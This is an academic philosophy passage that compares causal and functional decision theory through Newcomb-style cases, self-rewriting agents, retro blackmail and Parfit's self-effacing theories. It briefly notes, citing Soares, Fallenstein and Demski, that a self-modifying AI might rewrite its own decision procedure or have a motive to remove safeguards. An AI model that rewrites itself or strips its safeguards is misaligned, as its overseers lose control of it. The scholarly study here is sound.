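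*Assure and Threaten* attempts such an argument. Gauthier thinks critics are misled by a parallel between action and belief. Beliefs are judged by their truth, which doesn't depend on how people reason, so a profitable way of forming beliefs can still lead to false ones. He denies that single acts have any comparable standard. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it selects, and that an act is rational if such deliberation selects it. On this view, Levy's parity argument lacks a starting point, because the act of drinking cannot be assessed separately from the deliberation that selects it.

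This is the main point of disagreement, and the cases alone do not settle it. Gauthier concedes that his opponents' position is consistent. He claims only that an account of rational action is better if deliberating rationally, as the account defines it, does not defeat the deliberator's own aim. A critic who thinks that a true account could be a bad guide to deliberation has no reason to share that preference.

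## What causal decision theory would replace itself with

Gauthier held that a straightforward maximizer who could choose a disposition would choose the one Gauthier himself defended. A CDT agent who expects to meet the predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise has reason to change how she decides, if she can. But if she uses CDT to choose the replacement, she won't choose FDT, even though FDT agents collect the million.

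### Rewriting at 7 p.m.

Suppose an agent will choose between the boxes at 9 p.m., and at 7 p.m. she has one chance to rewrite the procedure she will use. The rewrite is free and permanent. She is still a CDT agent at 7 p.m., so she compares the possible rewrites by their effects.

In the first version of the case, the predictor will examine her at 8 p.m. and then fill the opaque box or leave it empty. The predictor will find whatever she installs at 7 p.m. If she installs one-boxing, the predictor has a 99% chance of forecasting it and putting in the million, so she can expect $990,000. If she leaves her procedure alone, she will take both boxes, the predictor will very probably foresee this, and she can expect $11,000. An FDT agent arrives at the same two figures at 9 p.m., but the CDT agent can accept them at 7 p.m. for the ordinary reason that her choice still affects what goes into the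 box. She therefore installs one-boxing, and she would pay up to $979,000 for the opportunity.

In the second version, the predictor examined her at 6 p.m. and has already left, so nothing she installs at 7 p.m. can change what is in the box. If *q* is her probability that the million is there, her expected payoffs are as follows.

| When the predictor looks | Install one-boxing | Install two-boxing |
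|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 6 p.m. | $1,000,000 × *q* | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 |

The bottom row repeats the causal calculation for the original problem, so she installs two-boxing, which in practice means leaving herself as she is.

A predictor this good must have foreseen at 6 p.m. what she would install at 7 p.m., so if she installs one-boxing, the box is probably full. She may know this, but a CDT agent counts only what her act brings about, and installing one-boxing would be evidence that the box is full without causing it to be full. An agent who took that evidence as a reason to install one-boxing would already be reasoning like a one-boxer, so she would have no need to rewrite anything.

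If she doesn't yet know when the predictor looks, she will install a rule to take one box if the predictor looked after 7 p.m. and both boxes otherwise. Taking both after an early look earns her an extra $1,000. But she can only use this rule if she finds out by 9 p.m. when the predictor looked. Otherwise, she has to install one answer for both cases. One-boxing then gains $979,000 if the predictor looks late and loses $1,000 if the predictor looked early, so she should install it as long as the chance of a late look is better than one in 980.

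An FDT agent takes one box in both versions. The time of the prediction does not matter to her, as long as the predictor used an accurate model of how she decides.

### Son-of-CDT

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, derive the general rule behind such cases. A CDT agent who can rewrite herself at some time *t* treats everything the rewrite cannot affect as settled. She works out what would happen if she installed each possible way of responding to later situations at *t*, and installs the best one. From then on she follows it, even when a fresh causal calculation would favour something else. This successor is nicknamed son-of-CDT.

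Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a program that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The program can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, a CDT program rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it will make no change at time 3, because it can no longer influence the other copy. If the other copy cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting. The program has the same goals at both times, and its recommendation changes only because it has less influence at time 3.

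CDT recommends adopting son-of-CDT, so if the recommendation inference is sound, taking CDT as procedure A shows that son-of-CDT is better than CDT. This doesn't support FDT. A CDT agent considering both candidates at 7 p.m. would rank FDT below son-of-CDT, because FDT would cost her $1,000 whenever the predictor had looked early. Anyone who used the inference to argue for FDT would therefore have an equally good argument that son-of-CDT is better than FDT.

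FDT's defenders cannot accept that conclusion, since they think son-of-CDT makes the wrong choice whenever the prediction came before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein, who favour a close relative of FDT called updateless decision theory, write that self-modifying systems approximating CDT "would not converge on a satisfactory decision procedure". A defender of FDT might still accept CDT's recommendation that the agent should change, but not its recommendation about what she should change into. However, CDT recommends changing only because of what the rewrite will cause. That reason supports one-boxing when the predictor looks at 8 p.m. but not when the predictor looked at 6 p.m., which is the case where FDT and son-of-CDT disagree.

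### Retro blackmail

The exception loses $1,000 in the opaque-box case, which may not seem like much of a defect, so Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the same exception costs $100 million.

It starts from an ordinary blackmail problem. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them $150 million. Once the virus is released, only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. The researcher will release it only when confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But if it can rewrite itself before the researcher gets its code, it makes itself refuse to pay, and the researcher doesn't release the virus.

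In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from its original code. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains this code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher takes that possibility into account. Let *r* be the probability the agent assigns to the virus being released. If the agent rewrites itself to refuse payment, it expects to lose $150 million × *r*. If it remains willing to pay, it expects to lose $100 million × *r*. Rewriting itself doesn't change *r*, because the researcher's forecast is based on the original code. So the agent doesn't rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent certain of being blackmailed might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

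The researcher, who can work all this out from the original code, releases the virus and collects the money. The researcher would never have contacted an agent whose original code would have led it to accept the patch.

Rewriting itself earlier does not help the agent, because it can never affect its original code. Even a version of son-of-CDT installed in its first second would still pay. The programmer who writes the original code can affect the researcher's forecast, so a programmer who reasons by CDT will write an agent that refuses. CDT therefore recommends refusal to the programmer and payment to the program, even if they have the same aims and the same information about the blackmailer. CDT does not recommend a single replacement for itself, because its recommendation depends on what whoever is using it can still influence.

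A causal decision theorist who is content to take both boxes from an early predictor will likewise say that the agent here made the best of a situation it could not prevent. The case is more worrying for someone who builds such agents, since anyone with a copy of the original code could put the agent in that situation.

### What critics of CDT infer

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper on a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. CDT is reflectively inconsistent in this sense whenever the agent expects to face a predictor who has not yet examined her. Yudkowsky does not conclude from this alone that CDT is irrational, and he writes that the criterion is "definitely too broad" as a test of irrationality.

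Yudkowsky's example is the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence that can read thoughts tells a mother to choose between two boxes purely by alphabetical order, or it will kill her daughter. Picking the right box in order to save her daughter would fail, because the superintelligence would detect that reasoning. If the mother could edit her own mind, she should make herself choose alphabetically this once. This doesn't count against her usual decision procedure, and Yudkowsky would think worse of any procedure that did not recommend the edit.

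To argue against CDT, Yudkowsky therefore has to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the Alphabetical Box. He does this with an early version of the fairness condition. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people choose, while the superintelligence punishes a method of choosing. He then argues that a CDT agent foresees doing badly on a fair problem and would rather decide differently.

This is more careful than the recommendation inference because it does not assume that whatever the agent would switch to is better. Yudkowsky says she might prefer "some third algorithm" to both CDT and a version of CDT patched to one-box. In the paper's abstract, he makes the bolder claim that a causal agent who must either stay as she is or imitate his theory will imitate it "on a large class of problems". That may well be true, but only because she is limited to those two options. She would choose son-of-CDT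 if it were available.

Soares and Fallenstein draw a different lesson. They asked whether programmers could leave decision theory to a machine that would correct its own faults. A CDT machine would correct some of them, but in the retro blackmail problem it would pay to keep one. They conclude that giving a machine the right goals isn't enough, and that its designers must also give it the right way to work out what would happen if it acted differently. This argument requires the recommendation inference to fail, since the danger is that a CDT machine would adopt a bad successor.

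Yudkowsky and Soares go further, writing that "we would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use", and that CDT does not. They give a theory that recommends abandoning itself at the first opportunity some credit for recognizing "its own flaws", but consider it a weak candidate for the true account of rationality. Their conclusion about CDT leaves open which other theory is right.

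In using the word "flaws", Yudkowsky and Soares assume what they need to show. The calculation at 7 p.m. showed that an agent who will take both boxes does worse if the predictor has yet to look, but it did not show that taking both boxes at 9 p.m. is an error. To conclude that there is a flaw, they add that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. This is very close to Gauthier's step from a disposition to the acts it produces, and it needs the same defence. They say that this argument gets its force from another, that FDT agents get more of what they want. If so, a CDT agent's wish to change adds little evidence of its own, and the case against CDT depends on whether FDT agents really do better in a sense that bears on rational choice.

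### Choosing a better problem

A causal decision theorist can explain the agent's wish to switch without admitting any fault in the theory. At 7 p.m. she is choosing which problem she will face at 9 p.m. If she installs one-boxing in time, the box will very probably be full, and her options will be worth $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If she doesn't, her options will probably be worth nothing and $1,000. The first pair is far better, so she should install one-boxing. Whichever pair she faces, taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more.

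People often get better options only by agreeing not to take the best one. For example, a firm may refuse to hire an applicant unless she signs a contract not to work for a competitor for a year. If a competitor offers her twice the salary a month later, her agreement may be a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that the offer was worse than her job.

Yudkowsky states this reply fairly. He contrasts the CDT agent with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted. The CDT agent expects no such change. She prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both 7 p.m. and 9 p.m., and she commits herself only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky answers that people who decide on the spot to take one box do just as well as people who committed beforehand. He thinks it is inconsistent to pay to decide early if the result is the same either way.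 The causal decision theorist will say that people who commit in time bring about their good fortune, while those who decide on the spot "merely receive the same outcome". The two sides disagree about whether the cause of the outcome matters, and Yudkowsky acknowledges at that point that he has not yet shown that only outcomes count.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument about the smoking lesion. A CDT agent who would commit in advance to one-boxing would refuse to commit to giving up smoking, because quitting would do nothing about the lesion. They conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to a decision, although two-boxers tend to treat them as alike. The problems do differ before the predictor looks, because the agent can influence the predictor but not the lesion. Once the predictor has looked, a CDT agent would refuse both commitments, so the contrast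 does not show that the choice at 9 p.m. differs from the choice to smoke.

Students of the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defended one-boxing by saying that a commitment to it would make the million likely. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that anyone who can commit before the prediction should do so, but he argues that this turns one's later self into an automaton, which carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. On this view, CDT recommends at 7 p.m. that one avoid having to make a decision at 9 p.m., rather than that one adopt a rival way of making it. That seems right about someone who straps her hand to the opaque box. It is less convincing about an agent who installs son-of-CDT, since she will still take in information and calculate, though by a different rule.

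Other causal decision theorists accept the apparent inconsistency. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce hold that it is rational to favour one-boxing in advance and two-boxing when the time comes.

A CDT agent might also change her desires and keep her decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests that a designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail could make it vengeful enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying. Similarly, if the CDT agent could acquire at 7 p.m. a distaste for taking the transparent box that outweighed $1,000, she would take one box at 9 p.m. by an ordinary causal calculation. As with MacIntosh's new preference for keeping faith, she would get the benefit of changing without adopting another decision procedure, so her wish to change need not be a wish for a better procedure.

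### The excuse that the agent could not bind herself

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne made a bolder defence in 2004, arguing that a decision theory is not at fault if it leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves in advance. In their view, such people lack a useful ability. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and argues that it is false.

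In the case called Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and being expelled from Eden is worth −10. God will expel her if she accepts infinitely many pieces. No single piece can make the difference between accepting finitely many and infinitely many, so she gains by accepting any given piece, whatever she does about the others. Eve therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

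Meacham objects that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, with more options. She may have been fine in that problem, but this does not excuse the theory's advice in the one she faces. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not to blame for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. This does not help here, because some theories do avoid the bad result without binding. One is what he calls committal decision theory, which tells a person to follow the overall strategy that was best according to her initial beliefs and values. If Eve followed it, she would stop in time without having to bind herself.

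Binding herself would not always help a CDT agent. Meacham imagines a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. No matter how early in life she binds herself, she can't affect the forecast, so she will still take both boxes. The retro blackmail problem has the same structure, because the prediction there is based on the agent's original code and later changes to the code can't affect it.

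Meacham's objection is more damaging in Eden than in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist thinks that taking both boxes is right, so she doesn't need to excuse it and loses nothing if the Binding Principle is false. Eve can't blame a predictor for her expulsion, because her own choices cause it, and she can foresee it. Meacham counts results like hers against standard decision theory, to be weighed with everything else, but he allows that some form of it may still be the most plausible theory.

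His objection doesn't lead straight to FDT either. Committal decision theory has a causal and an evidential version. The causal version amounts to son-of-CDT with the date of the switch moved back to the start of the agent's life. It still takes both boxes when the forecast was made before the agent existed. Soares and Fallenstein reach a similar result about a version of CDT that selects whole policies. An agent using it would refuse to pay in the ordinary blackmail problem but would still pay in the retro one.

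Selecting whole plans can also cost a CDT agent money. Schwarz describes a choice between two doors. Behind the left door is a transparent box with $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever one she thinks the agent would take. The agent has no idea which box that is, so she gives the plan "go right and take the black box" an even chance of finding the money, which makes it worth $5. The plan to take the white box is worth the same, so the best complete plan is to go left for $7. But if she goes right and leaves the choice of box until later, she will almost certainly pick the one with the $10. Here a CDT agent who decides one step at a time does better than one who adopts the plan that CDT ranks highest.

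### Whose results count

Whether FDT agents do better depends on the test, and Schwarz proposes one that favours CDT. In a comment below *On Functional Decision Theory*, he suggests comparing theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Purely selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test, though perhaps not on the lifetime comparison. The lifetime comparison corresponds to 7 p.m. in the example, when the problem the agent will face is still open, and Schwarz's test corresponds to 9 p.m., when it is fixed. Schwarz grants that he cannot prove his test is better.

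Schwarz's case of Procreation is a problem for FDT on either test. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have lived. So FDT recommends having children, and he ends up miserable. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

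Son-of-CDT would give the man better advice. His father chose before the man could have rewritten his own decision procedure, so son-of-CDT would tell him to ignore that choice and stay childless. The exception for earlier events looks like common sense here, although in Newcomb's problem it looks arbitrary, as though someone had added it just to save $1,000. FDT's defenders may reply that the man is taking his own existence for granted, but many people will think he is entitled to.

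A more recent proposal takes the earlier point of view. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, scores a theory by what would happen if someone enforced it across a population, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best score goes to a new theory on which people choose the option that is best for themselves according to their own subjective model. This is a precise way to compare theories, but enforcing a theory is an intervention with effects of its own, like the rewrite at 7 p.m. A causal decision theorist can agree that a high score is a good reason for a school to teach the theory, and still ask whether a pupil already facing the boxes should leave $1,000 behind.

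### Whether every theory has this problem

If every decision theory recommended against its own use once predictors were involved, the fact that CDT does so would be no reason to prefer a rival. In the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) asks, but does not answer, whether all our theories are self-undermining when there is "act-state dependence", meaning that how the world is depends in some way on what the agent does. A theory is self-undermining if choosing as it directs is impermissible by its own standards.

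CDT is self-undermining in this sense whenever the predictor has not yet examined the agent, since any procedure that agrees with CDT takes both boxes and is therefore worth far less at 7 p.m. than one that doesn't. EDT has similar trouble when both boxes are transparent. FDT's supporters have long hoped to do better. A 2009 post, *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*, promised agents who "see no need to modify their own source code". Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is stable, "so far as we know", in fair problems. They imagine a blackmailer who can do $1,000,000 of damage, sends a letter demanding $1,000, and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. An FDT agent expects to lose $900 if she is disposed to refuse and $1,000 if she is disposed to pay. She still makes this comparison after receiving the letter, so she doesn't want to switch to CDT.

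Meacham's committal theory suggests why the answer to Pettigrew's question may be no. A theory that ranks whole strategies and requires people to follow the best one already requires them to choose in the way it ranks highest. When strategies tie, however, permitting any act that belongs to a best strategy can go wrong. Suppose an agent will choose a red or a blue card, either on Monday or on Tuesday, and her card will be worth $100 only if a predictor foresaw that she would take the same colour on either day. "Always red" and "always blue" are equally good, so the theory would allow red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and an agent inclined to choose that way would get nothing. To avoid undermining itself even in part, the theory has to require people to settle on one strategy and keep to it.

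This kind of stability matters in AI research because a safeguard is of little use if the system has a motive to remove it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an AI system would persist if it could modify itself, and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

No theory is stable everywhere, because a predictor can always reward people for the method they use, as in the Alphabetical Box. FDT may also be unstable in less contrived cases. Suppose the predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning and only scans for a brain trait that usually goes with one-boxing. An FDT agent should treat this trait like the smoking lesion and take both boxes at 9 p.m. But if she could give herself the trait at 7 p.m., along with the one-boxing habit it produces, she would have the same reason to do so as a CDT agent would. Yudkowsky and Soares might call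 this problem unfair, since the payoff depends on a trait and not on what she does, but it is at least as realistic as a problem in which the predictor has a near-perfect model of her mind. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) sets out a concrete Newcomb problem with no fantastic elements, on the principle that a viable decision theory should work for problems that could occur. The paper concludes that if the wealth of one-boxers counts against CDT in that problem, it counts equally against FDT.

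## The difference between a true standard and a useful method

CDT's advice to stop using CDT counts against the theory only if a true account of rational choice must also be a good method of choosing. Moral philosophers had already argued over a similar assumption about utilitarianism. According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would produce more well-being overall. Critics objected that nobody could live by this, because people seldom know all the effects of their actions or have time to add them up.

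In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) replied that critics who raise such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. On his view, act utilitarianism is a standard of rightness, which can be correct even if nobody reasons by it. In the hardware clerk's case, the standard for a correct price is the true sum of the items, and guessing and using a calculator are two ways of trying to find it.

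A standard can favour a method that sometimes violates it. Suppose a nurse often has to choose between two drugs, and the right drug is the one that would do the patient more good. She picks it 70% of the time when she weighs the evidence herself and 90% of the time when she follows the hospital's protocol. If her mistakes are equally serious either way, she should follow the protocol, even though it leads her to the wrong drug in one case out of ten. That doesn't make the protocol a better account of which drug is right, because nobody could count its mistakes without a separate standard to compare it with.

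Philosophers call the moral version of this view indirect utilitarianism, and *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) associates it with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. Decision theory allows the same separation. Some arguments for maximising expected utility show that people who violate certain rules will sometimes make choices that are sure to leave them worse off than they could have been. In an online essay, Clifton and a co-author point out that these arguments require only that people's behaviour *could* be modelled as maximising expected utility, not that they must decide by working out probabilities and utilities.

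### Theories that are bad to aim at

Parfit calls a theory *indirectly self-defeating* for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives him makes him achieve them less well on the whole. His main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself.

This can happen because the person makes mistakes. Someone who steals whenever he thinks he won't be caught may be wrong about that and end up in prison. Parfit sets such cases aside because the fault is the thief's, not the theory's. He is more interested in people who never make a mistake and still do badly. A man whose car has broken down in the desert at midnight offers the only passing driver a reward for taking him home. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. The driver can see that the man wouldn't pay once he was home, and leaves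 him in the desert for the night. Like Gauthier's farmer, the man loses out because of what he is disposed to do, not because of anything he does.

Parfit denies that the self-interest theory fails in its own terms here. The theory implies that the most rational disposition is never to act against one's own interests. But its only aim for the man is that his life go as well as possible, so on this theory he should become trustworthy if he can.

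The standard might even imply that he should stop believing it. Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. In debates about decision theory, the word usually has a weaker meaning, used here. A standard is self-effacing if it implies that people should not decide by applying it, even if they go on believing it. The nurse's standard is self-effacing in this sense, since she can follow the protocol and still believe that the right drug is the one that does the most good.

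### Whether a self-effacing theory can be true

Parfit argues that a theory can be true even if it is self-effacing in the stronger sense. People would like the best theory to recommend believing itself, because otherwise the truth about rationality would be "depressingly convoluted". But he thinks nothing guarantees that the truth is simple.

Parfit imagines that Satan knows which theory of rationality is best and makes believing it have bad effects by that theory's own measure. If the best theory is the self-interest theory, Satan makes its believers' lives go worse. If it is another theory, he makes its believers do badly at whatever it tells them to aim at. People would then be better off not believing the best theory, but Satan's interference would not make it less correct. Parfit allows that bad effects might refute a theory if they came from successfully doing what it says, which he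 calls direct self-defeat.

Another of his cases is meant to persuade people who reject consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their outcomes are. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man knows that he will later be blackmailed with the film and will commit minor crimes to save his career. Most people would say that he should allow the filming to save his children, but that he will act wrongly when he commits the crimes. So most people already accept that a sound moral theory can tell someone to cause his own future wrongdoing.

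Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, thinks that Parfit is too lenient toward the self-interest theory. Suppose that the man in the desert tries to become trustworthy and can't. He has acted as rationally as he could, and he has the disposition that the theory ranks as most rational. He is stranded *because* he is so rational by the theory's measure. Adams argues that this should count against a theory of rationality if it matters at all whether people achieve the aims the theory gives them. He adds that someone who cared about being rational might stop caring after learning that it was rational to try to become less rational.

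This shows that the self-interest theory can be disappointing, but not that it is false. The man's disposition loses him the lift only because the driver can read it and acts on what he reads. Parfit would say that this is a fact about the man's situation, like Satan's interference.

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*, a 2008 article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, raises a different objection. If people can't achieve a theory's aims by trying to follow it, the same obstacle may stop them from achieving those aims by trying to adopt the dispositions it recommends. For example, a man who can't sleep because he is trying too hard may be no better off if he tries hard to relax. Someone who has this problem with a moral theory can't use it even indirectly, but that again concerns the theory's usefulness to him, not its truth.

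Adams has a stronger argument about morality. He thinks that calling a kind of conduct morally wrong partly means that people should generally discourage it publicly as wrong. If so, a theory that people ought to keep secret isn't a theory of moral right and wrong. He contrasts this with nuclear physics, where a claim can be true even if publishing it would be dangerous. Claims about rational choice seem closer to physics in this respect. Someone who says that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational isn't also saying that schools should teach children to do so. So even if Adams is right about morality, his argument does little to undermine a self-effacing theory of rational choice.

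### The five-step argument against CDT

"CDT" can mean a standard or a procedure, and it helps to have a label for each:

- **R_CDT** is the claim that a choice is rational only if its causal effects are the best in expectation.
- **P_CDT** is the procedure of always choosing as R_CDT says it is rational to choose.

A person can accept R_CDT and still try not to use P_CDT. At 7 p.m., with the predictor due at 8, R_CDT implies that the agent should install one-boxing, which means giving up P_CDT. R_CDT is therefore self-effacing in that situation. Someone who thinks that this refutes it could argue as follows:

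1. Over their lives, people who use P_CDT can expect less utility than people who use certain other procedures.
2. People should use whichever procedure gives them the most expected utility over their lives.
3. So people should not use P_CDT.
4. If people should not use the procedure that goes with a standard, the standard is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

A causal decision theorist who expects to meet predictors can consistently accept the first three lines and still believe that taking one box at 9 p.m. is irrational. The argument therefore depends on line 4, which I will call *No Self-Effacement*.

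Unlike Gauthier's original argument, this one isn't open to Kagan's dilemma about relying on a theory one takes to be false. It assumes R_CDT only to show that R_CDT conflicts with line 4, and it is legitimate to argue from an assumption to refute it. But its conclusion is weaker than that of the recommendation inference, since it doesn't identify a better standard.

As it stands, No Self-Effacement is far too strong. The nurse shouldn't choose drugs by asking which would do the most good, so the principle would imply that the right drug is not the one that would do the most good. A critic of CDT could avoid this by limiting the principle to people who apply a standard without mistakes. The nurse's case would then be irrelevant, because she follows the protocol only to avoid her own errors.

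But in a world with Parfit's Satan, even perfect users of the true standard would do better with another one, so the limited version would wrongly imply that no standard is true there. The critic therefore has to exclude cases in which someone rewards or punishes people for how they think, much as Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their comparison to "fair" problems. People disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is fair, so a causal decision theorist can accept the restricted principle and deny that it applies to her.

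### A principle on the other side

Many people drawn to CDT are also drawn to *Don't Make Things Worse*, the principle that it is not rational to make a choice that will definitely make things worse. This principle conflicts with No Self-Effacement, as a case called Bomb shows.

A predictor that makes one mistake in a trillion forecasts whether a woman would open a transparent box if she saw a bomb inside. If it forecasts that she would, it puts $1,000,000 in the box. Otherwise it puts in a bomb, which will kill her only if she opens the box. Before the forecast, she would benefit from becoming someone who would open the box whatever she saw. She would then almost certainly find the million, with a one-in-a-trillion risk of dying. If she valued her life at $10 million, that risk would cost her a thousandth of a cent. If she were instead someone who would leave a bomb alone, she would almost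 certainly find one and get nothing.

Now suppose she becomes such a person, the predictor makes its one mistake, and she is looking at a bomb. She will die if she opens the box and live if she leaves it. According to the principle Don't Make Things Worse, it would be irrational to open it.

Leaving the bomb alone is the rational choice according to any standard that agrees with this principle. People who always followed the standard would therefore leave it alone, and could expect far less than people who would open the box. By line 2 of the argument, they should use a different procedure. No Self-Effacement then implies that the standard is false. So anyone who accepts line 2 has to give up one of the two principles.

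CDT and EDT, like Don't Make Things Worse, imply that the woman should leave the box closed, since she can see the bomb and opening the box would both cause her death and be very bad news. An FDT agent opens it. FDT's defenders reply that someone who complains about this is like a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses against odds of a trillion to one, and then calls the bet foolish. The comparison supports her decision to become a person who opens the box, but it is less helpful once the bomb is in front of her, because she can still walk away, whereas the gambler has already lost.

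Opening the box makes things worse for her now, but it follows a plan that looked excellent beforehand. On the updateless view, she should keep judging her options as she would have before she saw the bomb, when she cared about all the ways things might turn out. Once she takes the bomb as given, she stops giving weight to the possibility in which the same plan wins her a million. This explains why the two judgments differ, but it does not show that she should follow the earlier one.

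### Whether CDT still has a use

Defenders of FDT also argue that if CDT is self-effacing, the causal decision theorist might as well switch to FDT completely. She accepts R_CDT partly because she finds Don't Make Things Worse compelling. But R_CDT tells her to install son-of-CDT, which takes one box only if the predictor looks after the switch. In Bomb, son-of-CDT would open the box with the bomb if the forecast came after the switch. It therefore sometimes makes things worse, so by adopting it she gives up the principle that made CDT attractive. It also earns less than FDT when the predictor looks before the switch.

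She can answer that she hasn't given up the principle, because it is about choices, not procedures. She thinks it was rational to install son-of-CDT and that it would be irrational to open the box. She rejects a different and much less attractive principle, that it is irrational to commit oneself to a policy that will sometimes make things worse. For example, refunding anyone who brings back an item within a month may be good for a shop's business, even though the shop will sometimes take a pure loss by refunding a tourist who is about to leave the country and whom it will never see again.

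Critics may doubt that people's intuitions distinguish so carefully between choices and policies. "A rational person would not make a choice that definitely makes things worse" sounds about as plausible as the original principle, but it is false on this view if the rational person has already installed son-of-CDT. This is a fair reason to trust the intuition somewhat less, but it doesn't help FDT much, because an FDT agent violates both versions of the principle.

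Another objection is that a standard is idle if nobody should use it. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that if consequentialism implied that everyone should believe something else, it would no longer determine how anyone thought. Parfit replies that it would still have had an effect, because people would hold their new beliefs as a result of having followed it. He also doubts that consequentialism would require everyone to forget it. If everyone did, and circumstances changed so that the new beliefs became disastrous, nobody would know that they needed revising. A few people should therefore keep the old theory and a record of why the others gave it up.

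R_CDT also determines which procedure the agent should install at 7 p.m., including the exception for predictors who have already looked at her. It applies as well to anyone who can't install a procedure before facing the boxes. But a causal decision theorist can't combine R_CDT with FDT as her procedure, because R_CDT ranks FDT below son-of-CDT.

### The argument from higher earnings

Some defenders of FDT regard self-effacement as a side issue. Their main argument is that FDT agents get more of what they want. They argue that people who care about anything more than which method they use to make decisions should choose the method that gets them more of what they want.

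Causal decision theorists also want money and happiness, but they can disagree with FDT's defenders about which procedure is "more profitable." If that means higher expected utility, each theory calculates it differently. Son-of-CDT is the best procedure to adopt by the causal calculation, while FDT is the best by its own. It is therefore circular to argue that R_CDT is false because its successor scores lower on FDT's measure.

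Counting what people actually earn seems to avoid this. Earnings depend partly on luck, and winning the lottery doesn't make the bet rational, but luck mostly averages out in a large group. Suppose that 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers each face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who examined them long ago and is right 99% of the time.

| Group | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
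|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Everyone can agree that the one-boxers are much richer on average, but that the two-boxers did better by $1,000 both among people with a full box and among people with an empty box.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it is common in medicine. One hospital may have a higher overall survival rate than another only because more of its patients have mild cases, even though the second does better with both mild and severe cases. A patient should choose the second, because her choice won't change how ill she is. A causal decision theorist reasons the same way about the boxes. Since her choice won't change what is inside, she compares people whose boxes had the same contents and ignores the overall averages.

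FDT's defenders answer that the contents of the box, unlike the severity of an illness, depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. If that is the right way to think about her choice, we should compare the overall averages. Both sides accept every figure in the table, so the earnings can't settle whether that way of thinking is right.

### What intuitions can settle

Don't Make Things Worse is better supported than No Self-Effacement, so the dispute isn't just about which principle a person finds more attractive. Don't Make Things Worse appeals to something about the act itself that counts against it, which in Bomb is that the woman will die if she opens the box. No Self-Effacement is instead a claim about how a true standard must be related to the best procedure, and Parfit's examples give good reason to doubt it.

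This advantage is largest when the person can see what is in the box, as in Bomb. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist will say that leaving the $1,000 behind definitely makes things worse, since the contents of the opaque box are fixed. A one-boxer will deny this, because she expects to be much richer if she leaves the money. Don't Make Things Worse supports two-boxing only if "makes things worse" has a causal meaning, and the one-boxer has no reason to grant that. The principle is therefore a better argument against FDT's advice in Bomb than against one-boxing in general.

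One could also respond to the conflict by concluding that no standard of rational choice is correct. Arrow's theorem in voting theory shows that no method of ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, and perhaps the conditions people place on a standard of rational choice are also too demanding. But the conflict alone doesn't show that there is no correct standard. Someone who believes that a politician is both incompetent and the mastermind of a brilliant plot should give up one of those beliefs, but the contradiction gives them no reason to doubt that the politician exists.

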